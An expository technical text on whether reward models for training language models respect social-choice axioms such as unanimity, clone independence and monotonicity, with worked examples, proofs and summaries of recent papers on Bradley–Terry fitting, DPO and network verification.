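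A checker that has only the share of raters who prefer one response to another, for each pair, cannot always tell what group unanimity requires. For example, four raters could have the rankings $abc$, $cba$, $cab$ and $cab$, or the rankings $bac$, $cab$, $cab$ and $cab$. Every pairwise share is the same in both cases. If raters are grouped by their favourite response, most of each group in the first case prefers $a$ to $b$, so group unanimity requires $r(a)>r(b)$. In the second case, the rater whose favourite is $b$ prefers $b$ to $a$, so the groups disagree. PRISM and Community Alignment keep each rater's identity, so a checker can at least group their raters by recorded traits such as country or age, which is impossible with HH.

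## Unanimity over every possible response

A checker that has the labels can go through every unanimous pair in a dataset, but a reward model must also score texts outside it. Language models write text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^{100}=10^{500}$ strings of 100 tokens, the length of a short paragraph. Most of them are gibberish, but even if only two continuations made sense at each step, about $10^{30}$ strings would remain. When developers optimise a language model against the reward, the model moves towards high-scoring strings, even if raters have seen nothing similar.

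Nobody can list these strings, but a linear reward model scores a text using only its feature vector, or embedding. The reward models built on Gemma-2B reduce every text to 2,048 numbers, so the strings can be replaced with the continuous space $\mathbb{R}^{2048}$. This space contains the embedding of every possible text, along with many points that are not the embedding of any text. A proof can use the geometry of this space even though the space is infinite.

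### Good behaviour on the training responses

Removing the near-copy $c'$ from the four-response example leaves $a=(2,1)$, $b=(1,1)$ and $c=(0,0)$. The two groups of raters, with directions $(1,1)$ and $(-1,0)$, disagree about all three pairs, so every reward model satisfies PO on this dataset. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest at $\theta\approx(0.468,\,0)$, which gives the second feature zero weight.

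Suppose the language model writes a response with the features $(-1,2)$. Both groups give it a score of 1 and give $c$ a score of 0, so all raters prefer the new response. The reward model gives the new response a reward of $-0.468$ and ranks it below $c$. The model's perfect record on the training data did not reveal this failure, because no training pair tested what the model does when the raters agree. Free scores do not help either, because they assign no reward to a response outside the list.

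### A test that covers all directions

Hollender and Kraiczy extend PO from a finite list to the whole embedding space. If rater $i$ scores responses with a direction $v_i$, then whether the rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference $x$ between their feature vectors. The length of $x$ does not matter, only where it points. A reward direction $\theta$ satisfies the extended axiom if

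$$\forall x:\quad \bigl(\forall i:\ \langle v_i,x\rangle>0\bigr)\;\Rightarrow\;\langle\theta,x\rangle>0 .$$

This covers a continuum of cases, as input monotonicity does, but here everything is linear, which allows an exact test. Suppose at least one direction $x_0$ pleases all the raters. Then $\theta$ satisfies the axiom exactly when it is nonzero and

$$\theta=\lambda_1v_1+\dots+\lambda_nv_n\quad\text{with all }\lambda_i\ge 0 .$$

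The vectors of this form make up the cone of the raters' directions. For one half of the proof, if $\theta$ is such a combination and $x$ pleases everyone, then $\langle\theta,x\rangle=\sum_i\lambda_i\langle v_i,x\rangle$, which is positive because no term is negative and at least one $\lambda_i$ is positive.

The other half uses Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities. If $\theta$ lies outside the cone, the lemma gives a vector $z$ with $\langle v_i,z\rangle\ge0$ for every rater and $\langle\theta,z\rangle<0$. Some raters may be indifferent to $z$, but adding a small multiple of $x_0$ gives a direction that every rater strictly prefers and along which the reward is still negative, which violates the axiom. The case $\theta=0$ also fails because it ties every pair.

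Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under suitable conditions, a collective utility that respects unanimity must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) uses Farkas' lemma to prove a version for merging two groups. Its Pareto condition is stricter than PO because if one group strictly prefers an option and the other is indifferent, the merged group must strictly prefer it too. Both weights must then be positive. PO as stated above allows zero weights, so a reward model that copies one rater and ignores everyone else satisfies it.

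A linear program can find the weights or establish that none exist. With three principles as raters and 2,048 features, this is a tiny problem with 2,048 equations in three unknowns. If the model passes, the weights are a certificate that anyone can check by adding up vectors. If it fails, a second linear program finds the vector $z$, and a third finds a direction that every rater favors or shows that there is none. If there is none, the axiom requires nothing. Nasipuri and colleagues also use a linear program, but theirs enforces the axioms on a finite list of responses and lets the rewards of those responses deviate from the linear model, subject to a penalty.

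In the four-response example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\theta\approx(0.331,\,0.207)$. The second feature fixes the weight on $(1,1)$ at 0.207, so the first feature requires a weight of $0.207-0.331=-0.124$ on $(-1,0)$. The model fails the test because this weight is negative. The vector from Farkas' lemma is $z=(-1,1)$, to which the first group is indifferent. Adding a tenth of $(-1,2)$, which both groups score positively, gives $(-1.1,\,1.2)$. The two groups score this direction at 0.1 and 1.1, while the model scores it at $-0.116$.

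The directions that please both groups span 45 degrees, and the model gets 13 of those degrees wrong. The mistake looked negligible on the training responses, where $c'$ scored only 0.0006 below $c$, but the gap grows in proportion to the distance from $c$. A new response at $(-0.8,\,1)$, in the same direction from $c$ but a hundred times as far away, scores 0.06 below $c$. If the starting model writes $c$ and the new response equally often and developers optimise with $\beta=50$, the optimised model writes $c$ about 18 times as often as the new response, even though everyone prefers the new one.

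### Near misses

The exact test is very strict when there are fewer raters than features. Three raters' directions span only a three-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space, and a trained $\theta$ even slightly outside that subspace fails. Suppose two raters have the directions $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$, and the model has learned $\theta=(1,\,1,\,0.001)$. Both raters favor a feature difference of $(1,1,-3000)$, but the model gives it a reward of $-1$. The two responses would have to differ enormously in a feature that neither rater cares about.

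The distance from $\theta$ to the nearest point of the cone is a more useful figure. When all raters agree on a pair of responses one unit apart, no reversed lead exceeds this distance, and some come arbitrarily close to it. The distance is 0.001 for the model just described and about 0.088 for the four-response example, where the model's largest lead between any two responses one unit apart is 0.39. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves a related result for Harsanyi's theorem, that a collective utility with only small Pareto violations is close to a weighted sum.

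### What the test assumes

Verifying unanimity requires knowing the raters' directions. Each comparison of two responses reveals only which side of a plane the rater's direction lies on, so a few comparisons leave a wide range of possible directions. In the four-response example, a 13-degree error in the first group's direction would be enough to reverse the verdict. Ge and colleagues suggest inferring each person's full ranking by fitting a parameter vector to that person's comparisons, but the typical participant in PRISM made 19 choices, far too few to determine 2,048 parameters.

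Written principles avoid this shortage because a language model does the labelling. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the linear model suits this case better, citing the linear representation hypothesis, that some high-level concepts correspond to directions in a network's embedding space. They call linearity a simplifying assumption. If a principle is not linear, for instance because it favours detail only up to a point, passing the test guarantees nothing about it.

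The embedding must also stay fixed. Halpern and colleagues describe the frozen embedding as an analytically convenient special case, since developers often train the embedding together with the last layer. Each update then changes the feature vectors of all texts, which requires estimating the raters' directions again.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the test can reject a model that never makes a mistake on real text. Suppose that the embeddings of all real texts in the example lie on the line through the origin and $(-1,2)$. The raters then agree about every pair, and the model ranks every pair as they do, because it gives $(-1,2)$ a positive reward of 0.083. It fails only because of directions in which no two texts differ. To show that a model that fails the test makes an error on real text, one has to find two texts whose difference lies in the bad range, preferably two answers to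 the same prompt, which again means searching through $10^{500}$ strings.

A pass, in contrast, also applies to unseen responses and, if the raters' directions are the same for every prompt, to unseen prompts. It remains valid when raters are added, because a combination of the old directions is still a combination when the new raters have zero weight, but removing a rater can invalidate it.

### Uniform comparison directions

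Training with the Bradley–Terry loss gives no general reason for $\theta$ to land in the cone. Hollender and Kraiczy found idealised data for which it always does. In their setting, the differences between compared responses point in all directions equally often and all have length 1. Each rater labels every direction, so the loss becomes

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\sum_i\int_{\|x\|=1,\ \langle v_i,x\rangle\ge0}\ell\bigl(-\langle\theta,x\rangle\bigr)\,dx .$$

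They prove that every minimiser satisfies PO over all directions if $\ell$ is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable with $\ell'(0)>0$, and if at least two raters have different directions. The Bradley–Terry loss satisfies these conditions on $\ell$.

The proof relies on the rotational symmetry of the data, which makes rater $i$'s share of the loss depend only on the length of $\theta$ and its angle to $v_i$. Turning $\theta$ towards $v_i$ lowers that share. Suppose $\theta$ gives a negative reward to a direction $x$ that every rater likes. Adding a little of $x$ to $\theta$ increases its inner product with every $v_i$. It also shortens $\theta$, because the two point in partly opposite directions, so the result can be stretched back to the original length. The right amounts of adding and stretching produce a vector of the same length that is closer in angle to every rater.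 Every rater's loss is then lower, so $\theta$ was not a minimiser.

For the Bradley–Terry loss, one can even calculate where $\theta$ points. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\int_{\|x\|=1}\sigma\bigl(\langle\theta,x\rangle\bigr)\,x\,dx\;=\;\frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|},$$

where $c$ depends only on the number of features. By symmetry, the left side points in the direction of $\theta$. The trained reward therefore points along the plain average of the raters' directions, each scaled to length 1, and this average lies in their cone. The formula also explains why two raters must differ. The left side is always shorter than $c$, so if all raters share one direction, no finite $\theta$ solves the equation. For the raters in the four-response example, the average is about $(0.14,\,0.47)$, which passes the test.

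Uniform directions do not guarantee that $\theta$ stays in the cone if the length of a difference depends on its direction. Hollender and Kraiczy construct a counterexample in the plane in which the differences trace out an ellipse. Two groups of almost equal size have almost opposite directions, so their disagreement nearly cancels out. The slight extra influence of the longer comparisons then pushes $\theta$ out of the cone. Lengths may vary at random if their distribution is the same for every direction and every rater.

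Developers can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the four-response example, this alone restores PO, even though six comparisons are far from uniform. The minimiser moves to about $(-0.22,\,1.90)$, which equals 1.90 times $(1,1)$ plus 2.12 times $(-1,0)$. But the model still violates PMC, because it now ranks $b$ above $a$ although two thirds of the raters prefer $a$.

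PMC can also fail with perfectly uniform data. Suppose 51% of raters have the direction $(1,0)$ and 49% have $(0,1)$. The first group is a majority on every pair, so PMC over all directions requires $\theta$ to point along $(1,0)$, but by the formula above, the fitted $\theta$ points along $(0.51,\,0.49)$. If two raters in a hundred moved from the first group to the second, PMC would require $\theta$ to turn by 90 degrees, while the fitted direction would turn by about two degrees. No rule that responds continuously to the groups' sizes can satisfy PMC here, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that a rule should.

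Uniform directions are much harder to achieve than equal lengths. The researchers suggest looking for imbalances with principal component analysis, which finds the directions where the data vary most, and then reweighting comparisons or collecting more. They leave open how many comparisons are needed. With a finite sample and only a few principles, $\theta$ will almost certainly fall slightly outside the thin cone, so the realistic goal is to get close to it. They also ask whether the embedding space has a natural measure for defining uniformity, since stretching one feature changes which datasets count as balanced.

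### Near-duplicate responses

As a side effect, dividing by length makes the comparison between $c'$ and $c$, two nearly identical responses, count as much as the comparison between $a$ and $c$. Halpern and colleagues point out that comparisons within a group of near-duplicates carry little information, and that the number of duplicates depends largely on how the responses were sampled. Ideally, adding a paraphrase to the dataset should leave the rewards almost unchanged.

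Social choice theorists call such duplicates clones. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding one doesn't change which of the other candidates can win. The Borda rule violates this condition, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show that Bradley–Terry fitting violates it too. In their example, 40% of raters lean towards the order $a,b,c$, 30% towards $c,a,b$ and 30% towards $b,c,a$. The raters choose with some randomness, which produces the win rates in the table. A response wins half the time against itself or its copy.

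| Response | Against $a$ | Against $b$ | Against $c$ | Total | Total after copying $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| $b$ | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| $c$ | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Free scores follow these totals. Before the copying, $a$ leads $b$ by 0.12 points of reward. Afterwards, although no rater has changed their mind, $a$ trails $b$ by 0.10, because $b$ does well against $c$ and that now counts twice.

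Merging exact copies before training would solve this case. Merging paraphrases does not work, because any cut-off creates a sudden jump between responses just inside it and those just outside. Procaccia and colleagues therefore require continuity. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance $\delta$, there is a distance $\varepsilon$ such that adding a response within $\varepsilon$ of an existing one changes no reward by more than $\delta$ and gives the two neighbours rewards within $\delta$ of each other. Like data monotonicity, this is a condition on pairs of training runs.

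Their solution is to weight the responses. Fix a region $S$ of the embedding space as the set of possible responses, and let $w(y)$ be the share of $S$ that lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the dataset. The new loss is

$$-\sum_{y,y'}w(y)\,w(y')\,P(y\succ y')\,\log\sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(y')\bigr)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2 ,$$

where $P(y\succ y')$ is the share of choices that favour $y$ and $\lambda>0$ penalises large rewards. A clone takes most of its weight from the response it resembles. For example, let $S$ be the unit square with responses at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. After a fourth response arrives at $(0.9,\,1)$, the first two weights are 0.34 and 0.24, and the pair in the corner has 0.42 in total. The closer the clone is to the original, the smaller the change. In the voting example, if the three responses start with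 equal weights, $c$ and its exact copy together have one third, and $a$ stays ahead of $b$.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust to approximate clones if no rater's reward changes faster than some fixed rate across the embedding space. They also assume that the recorded shares equal the true shares in the population, which requires many comparisons of every pair.

With free scores, the weighted method still satisfies PO, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has the higher weighted win rate. It can violate PO when the reward is linear. In the four-response example, suppose $a$ and $b$ have weight one third each and the near-copies $c$ and $c'$ have weight one sixth each. The minimiser is then close to the one for three responses at the start of this section, and $c'$ falls about 0.004 below $c$, several times as far as without the weights. Clone weights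 reduce the influence of the comparison between $c$ and $c'$, which is the only unanimous comparison here and the one that equal lengths strengthen.

The researchers also tried the method on text. They used GPT-4o mini to write short descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance, and to simulate three types of raters with different interests. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of those about food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and the reward model was a small neural network. Adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard loss, but romance stayed highest under the weighted loss. The weights were estimated from 100,000 random points in a space with 1,500 dimensions, or about 50 points per response.

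The experiment shows that clones can change the outcome, but the researchers designed it to do so and draw no conclusion about how often this happens in practice. The guarantee also depends on the choice of embedding, distance and region $S$. The researchers mainly use a unit cube for $S$, which may consist mostly of points that correspond to no sensible answer, although romance also ranked first when they used a region closer to the observed responses.

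Classical voting rules are not an easy replacement. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examines rules that are immune to exact clones, including instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. These rules generally lose their guarantee of immunity when the clones are only approximate. In real election data, however, they often behaved as if the guarantee still held, and did so more reliably the more similar the two candidates were.

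## Whether an added vote for a response raises its score

An added vote can reorder the rewards, as can a near-copy of a response. Data monotonicity requires that a vote for $a$ over $b$ not lower the reward of $a$. Fageot and colleagues point out that raters who see their honest votes lower the reward of the response they preferred may want to withdraw those votes or start voting tactically.

### Llama models before and after each training step

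Bareilles and colleagues looked for such failures in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the language model itself to the comparisons and needs no separate reward model. DPO takes the formula for the optimised policy from the first section and solves it for the reward:

$$r_\theta(x,y)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}+C(x).$$

The term $C(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which can then train $\pi_\theta$ directly.

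The researchers trained base and instruction-tuned versions of three Llama models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B) on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by AI. At every gradient step, they recorded how much the scores of the chosen and rejected responses changed. The chosen response's score should have risen and the rejected one's fallen, but each sometimes moved the wrong way. The base models tended to do better than the tuned ones, though not reliably.

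Reversals can also last for an entire training run. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small, older language model, on 100 comparisons from HH and recorded the average log-probabilities of the responses.

| Passes over the data | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
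| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The gap widened as intended, but a typical preferred response became about $10^{26}$ times less likely. A thousand passes is extreme, but much of the fall had happened by the hundredth. In models that handle both images and text, *ACPO* (2026) found that the reward of the chosen response rose briefly under DPO and then declined. Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers on it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) explains that this can happen because DPO optimises only the margin between the two responses and does not directly constrain the probability of either.

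These experiments are only indirect evidence about data monotonicity because they track one model through training, while the axiom is about two fully trained models whose datasets differ by one vote.

### What exactly has to rise

Let $r$ and $\pi$ be the reward and policy fitted to the original dataset, and $r'$ and $\pi'$ those fitted after the vote for $a$ over $b$. Bareilles and colleagues distinguish four requirements:

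| Variant | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Pairwise | $r'(a)-r'(b)\ge r(a)-r(b)$ |
| Fully pairwise | $r'(a)-r'(w)\ge r(a)-r(w)$ for every other response $w$ |
| Individual score | $r'(a)\ge r(a)$ |
| Individual probability | $\pi'(a)\ge \pi(a)$ |

The last two also require that the score or probability of $b$ not rise. A global version covers any number of added votes, while a local version covers only a vote with a tiny weight $\varepsilon$ and a minimum close to the old one. In a third version, $r'$ is the reward after a single gradient step on the new vote.

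Scores and probabilities can move in opposite directions. In the linear example from the first section, the features were $(1,0)$ for $a$, $(2,0)$ for $b$ and $(0,1)$ for $c$, and an extra vote for $a$ over $b$ changed the rewards from three zeros to $-0.69$, $-1.39$ and $0$. If the starting model produces all three equally often and $\beta=1$, the probability of $a$ falls from $1/3$ to $2/7$. Without $c$, the same vote would raise that probability from $1/2$ to $2/3$, even though the score of $a$ would still fall.

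An individual score also depends on the origin of the feature space. Subtracting $(2,0)$ from all three feature vectors leaves their differences unchanged, so training produces the same parameters. With the shifted vectors, the vote raises the score of $a$ from 0 to 0.69, but the probability of $a$ still drops to $2/7$ because the score of $c$ rises to 1.39. A fall in the score of $a$ is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the score also falls relative to those of other responses.

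Kim and colleagues define monotonicity as the requirement that a policy not become less likely to produce a response when that response moves up in some raters' rankings and nothing else changes. This applies to every response, while winner monotonicity, which leximax Copeland satisfies, applies only to the one in first place.

### Why the lead grows

Bareilles and colleagues prove local pairwise monotonicity for a wide class of models that includes DPO. Let $d(\theta)=r_\theta(a)-r_\theta(b)$ be the lead of $a$ over $b$, and let $\theta^*$ minimise the original loss $\mathcal L$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $d$ at $\theta^*$, and let $H$ be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of $\mathcal L$ at $\theta^*$. The theorem assumes that $g\neq0$ and that $H$ is positive definite, so the loss curves upwards in every direction at $\theta^*$.

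A vote of weight $\varepsilon$ adds $\varepsilon\ln(1+e^{-d(\theta)})$ to the loss. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)=\varepsilon\,\sigma(-d(\theta))\,\nabla d(\theta).$$

Near $\theta^*$ the left side is approximately $H(\theta-\theta^*)$. Solving for $\theta$ and inserting the result into $d$ gives

$$\theta-\theta^*\approx\varepsilon\,p\,H^{-1}g,\qquad d(\theta)-d(\theta^*)\approx\varepsilon\,p\;g^{\top}H^{-1}g,$$

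where $p=\sigma(-d(\theta^*))$ is the probability that the old model gave to the opposite verdict. The inverse of a positive definite matrix is positive definite, so the lead grows. The implicit function theorem makes this rigorous by guaranteeing that, for small $\varepsilon$, there is exactly one such minimum near $\theta^*$ and that it moves smoothly.

The proof requires a loss that always falls as the lead $d$ grows. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses the loss $(1-d)^2$, which pulls every lead towards 1. If $a$ already leads by 2, another vote for $a$ shrinks its lead.

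When the loss is strongly convex, as for a linear reward model with a penalty on large parameters, Bareilles and colleagues extend the result to whole votes by raising the vote's weight gradually from 0 to 1 and adding up the changes. In the linear example, a vote of weight $t$ produces a lead of $\ln(1+t)$, which is 0.69 at $t=1$, whereas the local formula alone would give 1.

For global minima, a shorter argument needs neither convexity nor small steps. Let $\theta$ minimise $\mathcal L$ and let $\theta'$ minimise $\mathcal L+\ell(-d)$, where $\ell(t)=\ln(1+e^t)$. Then

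$$\mathcal L(\theta)\le\mathcal L(\theta'),\qquad \mathcal L(\theta')+\ell(-d(\theta'))\le\mathcal L(\theta)+\ell(-d(\theta)).$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $\ell(-d(\theta'))\le\ell(-d(\theta))$, so $d(\theta')\ge d(\theta)$. With the Bradley–Terry loss, an added vote can therefore shrink the lead only if at least one of the two training runs misses the global minimum, as may happen with a large network.

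### Why the score can still fall

The same calculation for the score of $a$ alone gives

$$r_{\theta}(a)-r_{\theta^*}(a)\approx\varepsilon\,p\,(K_{aa}-K_{ab}),\qquad K_{ab}=\nabla r(a)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla r(b).$$

The number $K_{ab}$ measures how strongly $a$ and $b$ depend on the same parameters. In the linear example, two opposite votes and a slight penalty give $K_{aa}\approx2$ and $K_{ab}\approx4$ before the extra vote. $K_{ab}$ is larger because $b$ depends on the first parameter twice as much as $a$ does. Since $p=1/2$, the extra vote, of weight 0.1, lowers the score of $a$ by about 0.1.

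Local individual-score monotonicity holds if $K_{aa}\ge K_{ab}$ for every pair of responses $a$ and $b$. For a language model, $K$ has a row for every possible text, and Bareilles and colleagues consider the condition highly unlikely to hold.

For a single gradient step on the vote, the Hessian drops out. With $g_a$ and $g_b$ as the gradients of the two scores, the changes are

$$\Delta r(a)\approx\varepsilon p\,(\|g_a\|^2-g_a\cdot g_b),\qquad \Delta r(b)\approx\varepsilon p\,(g_a\cdot g_b-\|g_b\|^2).$$

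The chosen response $a$ loses score when the two gradients point in similar directions and the gradient of the rejected response $b$ is sufficiently longer. If $a$'s gradient is sufficiently longer instead, $b$ gains score. The two errors cannot happen together, because $a$'s lead over $b$ grows, and neither can happen if the gradients have equal length. This is consistent with *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which describes a link between likelihood displacement and pairs of responses that the model represents similarly. However, Bareilles and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not account for the score changes they recorded in the Llama models.

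### A retraining for every possible vote

Checking data monotonicity by brute force means retraining the model for every vote a rater might add. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, so there are 20,922 ways to add one vote to an existing pair. At ten GPU-hours per training run, the check would take about 209,000 GPU-hours and cover only one dataset and one added vote at a time. Random variation between otherwise identical runs could also easily hide the effect of one vote among 41,844, so a checker would have to fix the random seed or average over many runs.

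The local theorem gives the sign of the change in the lead without retraining, but it needs strong assumptions. In a linear reward model, each comparison adds curvature only along the difference between its two feature vectors. Without a penalty, a model with 2,048 features therefore needs at least 2,048 comparisons with linearly independent differences before $H$ is positive definite. A network with billions of parameters may have many flat directions, along which the minimum is not unique. If training stops early, the gradient at $\theta$ is not zero and the derivation does not apply. The theorem also does not rule out that retraining ends in a distant minimum where the lead is smaller.

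Influence functions, a standard tool for estimating how one training example affects a model, use the same inverse Hessian. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models built on Llama-3-8B. Inverting the Hessian is infeasible at that size, so they approximated the inverse and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, used a one-billion-parameter model and considered only the 0.12% of its parameters that they had fine-tuned, but still found that the method required a lot of computation.

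Such estimates cannot reveal a pairwise violation. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias add a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian to make it positive definite, and Min and colleagues use an approximation that is positive definite by construction. This makes the estimated effect of a vote on the favoured response's lead positive for any network. The estimated effect on that response's own score can be negative, so it could flag votes that lower the score of the response they favour. Both papers instead estimate effects on a validation loss, mainly to find bad labels. Retraining gave only weak support for Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's estimates. Removing the tenth of the data that looked most harmful improved accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant.

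### Scores that always rise

Free scores avoid the problem because no two responses share a parameter. Fageot, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons*, prove this for comparisons that can also record how strongly a rater prefers one response. Their estimator minimises

$$\frac1{2\tau^2}\sum_a r(a)^2+\sum_{(a,b,s)\in D}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr)-s\,\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

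where $s$ is the recorded strength in favour of $a$, and $\tau$ sets how weakly the first term pulls scores towards zero. The function $\Phi(t)=\ln\mathbb E[e^{st}]$ averages over the strengths one would expect for two equally good responses. If $s$ can only be $1$ or $-1$, then $\Phi(t)=\ln\cosh t$, and the sum is the Bradley–Terry loss with rewards on half the usual scale. For a slider from $-1$ to $1$ with all positions equally likely, $\Phi(t)=\ln(\sinh t/t)$. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare videos, uses the slider version to score them.

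When a rater strengthens a preference for $a$ over $b$, the score of $a$ changes at the rate $N_{aa}-N_{ab}$, where $N$ is the inverse of the Hessian, so the scores are monotone if this difference is never negative. The Hessian's diagonal entries are positive, its other entries are zero or negative, and each diagonal entry exceeds the combined size of the others in its row. The 2023 proof derives $N_{aa}>N_{ab}$ from these properties. In 2025, Fageot and colleagues gave a more intuitive proof that $N_{aa}\ge N_{ab}$. It uses a walker who moves at random between responses that raters have compared and may stop at any point. Up to a constant factor, $N_{ab}$ is the probability that a walker who starts at $b$ stops at $a$. This walker must first reach $a$, and from then on has the same chance of stopping there as one who started at $a$, so $N_{ab}$ cannot exceed $N_{aa}$.

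With free scores and a slight penalty, the extra vote in the linear example raises $a$ from 0 to 0.35, lowers $b$ to $-0.35$ and leaves $c$ at 0. Bareilles and colleagues prove the stronger result that $a$ gains on every other response, however many votes raters add for it. A policy optimised on these scores therefore also produces $a$ more often. Such a policy satisfies the definition of Kim and colleagues when every rater compares all pairs, because moving a response up a ranking changes only that response's own comparisons, always in its favour.

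The guarantee for added comparisons covers only votes of maximal strength. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) show in *The Benefits of Diversity* that a new comparison widens the preferred response's lead only if it is stronger than the model's expected strength. In the slider version, a lead of 3 for $a$ corresponds to an expected strength of 0.67, so a rater who prefers $a$ with strength 0.5 narrows that lead. Their model combines comparisons with ratings and can use feature vectors, but they prove only pairwise monotonicity for it.

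### Generalising to unseen responses

With free scores, a response that nobody has compared gets a score of exactly 0. The 2025 paper by Fageot and colleagues presents what they believe is the first model that both generalises and is monotone. The model computes scores from feature vectors, as a linear reward model does, and can include a penalty that pulls the scores of similar responses together.

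Monotonicity then depends on the features. Let $X$ be the matrix of inner products between all pairs of feature vectors. Monotonicity holds for any set of comparisons if, for every $\lambda>0$, the inverse of $X+\lambda I$ has the sign pattern and dominant diagonal described above for the Hessian, because the walker argument then applies again. With only two responses, monotonicity holds exactly when $x_a\cdot x_b$ is no greater than the squared length of either vector. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ violate this condition because their inner product is 2 and the shorter one has squared length 1.

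Sorting responses into non-overlapping classes always meets the condition. Each response's score is the sum of its class's weight and an individual correction. For example, if videos are classed by channel, a new video starts with its channel's weight.

Overlapping classes can break the guarantee. Suppose $a$ has only the first of two tags, $c$ has only the second, and $b$ has both. Either tag alone would give a monotone model. If the model uses both tags, with a quadratic version of the loss, $\tau=1$ and one comparison of each pair, then strengthening the preference for $a$ over $b$ by one unit lowers the score of $a$ by 1/8, $c$ by 3/8 and $b$ by 1/2. The vote reduces the weight of the second tag, which $b$ has and $a$ lacks. This also lowers the score of $c$, so $a$ leads $c$ by more than their comparison supports. The fit compensates by reducing the weight of the first tag, which lowers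 the score of $a$. An optimised policy would still write $a$ more often, because its score falls by less than those of $b$ and $c$.

Fageot and colleagues also tested random features for 2 to 15 responses. Models with many features per response were more likely to be monotone, while those with many more responses than features rarely were. A reward model with 2,048 features and an unlimited supply of texts has far more responses than features. Giving every response its own parameter and shrinking the shared features enough restores monotonicity for any given pattern of comparisons, but more shrinkage makes the model generalise less.

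In simulations with 20 responses in ten classes, the class-based model needed far fewer comparisons than free scores to reach the same accuracy. In another simulation, with 25 responses and 500 comparisons, combining individual parameters with random shared features was more accurate than using either alone. However, random features do not guarantee monotonicity. Both tests favour the new model because the researchers generated the scores from the same features that it used.

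The class-based model makes coarse predictions in exchange for its guarantee. It always gives responses in the same class equal scores, so it can violate PO on two new responses in the same class.

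## Proving that a small trained reward network is monotone

A reward model that reads text must handle every possible text. The problem is smaller if the network receives only a few scores for the text. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) built such a network in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. Ten language models, each instructed to judge one criterion such as truthfulness, clarity or harmlessness, score every answer. The network has one hidden layer of 32 to 128 ReLU units and combines the ten scores into one. The researchers trained it on answers from UltraFeedback to predict ratings given by simulated people.

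The judges are the raters here. The network's only input is an answer's ten scores, so a proof that covers every combination of scores also covers every possible text.

### Unanimity as monotonicity in every input

Let $u$ be the vector of an answer's scores, $A$ the box of possible score vectors and $N$ the network. A natural Pareto-type property is that no response that is worse on every input gets a higher reward:

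$$\forall u,u'\in A:\quad (\forall i:\ u_i<u'_i)\;\Rightarrow\;N(u)\le N(u').$$

As the first section showed, the Pareto-type property holds if $N$ is monotone in every input. On a box the converse is also true, so the two conditions are equivalent. Suppose raising a single score turns $u$ into $u'$ and lowers the reward. We then move $u$ slightly towards the corner of the box where all scores are lowest, and $u'$ slightly towards the corner where all are highest. Now $u'$ is better on every input, but because $N$ is continuous, it still has the lower reward if the moves are small enough, which violates the property.

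PO is slightly stronger than monotonicity because it requires a strictly higher reward. A network that gives every response a reward of 0 is monotone but violates PO. Adding a tiny positive multiple of the sum of all scores to a monotone network's output removes the ties, so a response that is better on every input always gets a strictly higher reward.

Requiring monotonicity makes sense only for inputs where more is always better, such as a judge's score for clarity. It doesn't make sense for the length of an answer.

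### Two copies of the network

Most verifiers ask what a network can output on one input, whereas monotonicity compares two. The usual solution is to run two copies of the same network side by side and treat them as one larger network. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, writes monotonicity in this way, as a specification with two calls to the same function. The verifier then looks for a counterexample:

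$$\text{find }u,u'\in A\ \text{ with }\ u_i\le u'_i\ \text{for all }i\ \text{ and }\ N(u)>N(u').$$

The network is monotone in every input if there is no pair of score vectors in which the second is at least as high as the first on every judge but gets a lower output. To check a single input, the query also requires the other judges' scores to be the same in both vectors. The query contains two copies of the network, so for ten judges and 128 hidden units it has 20 unknown scores and 256 hidden units.

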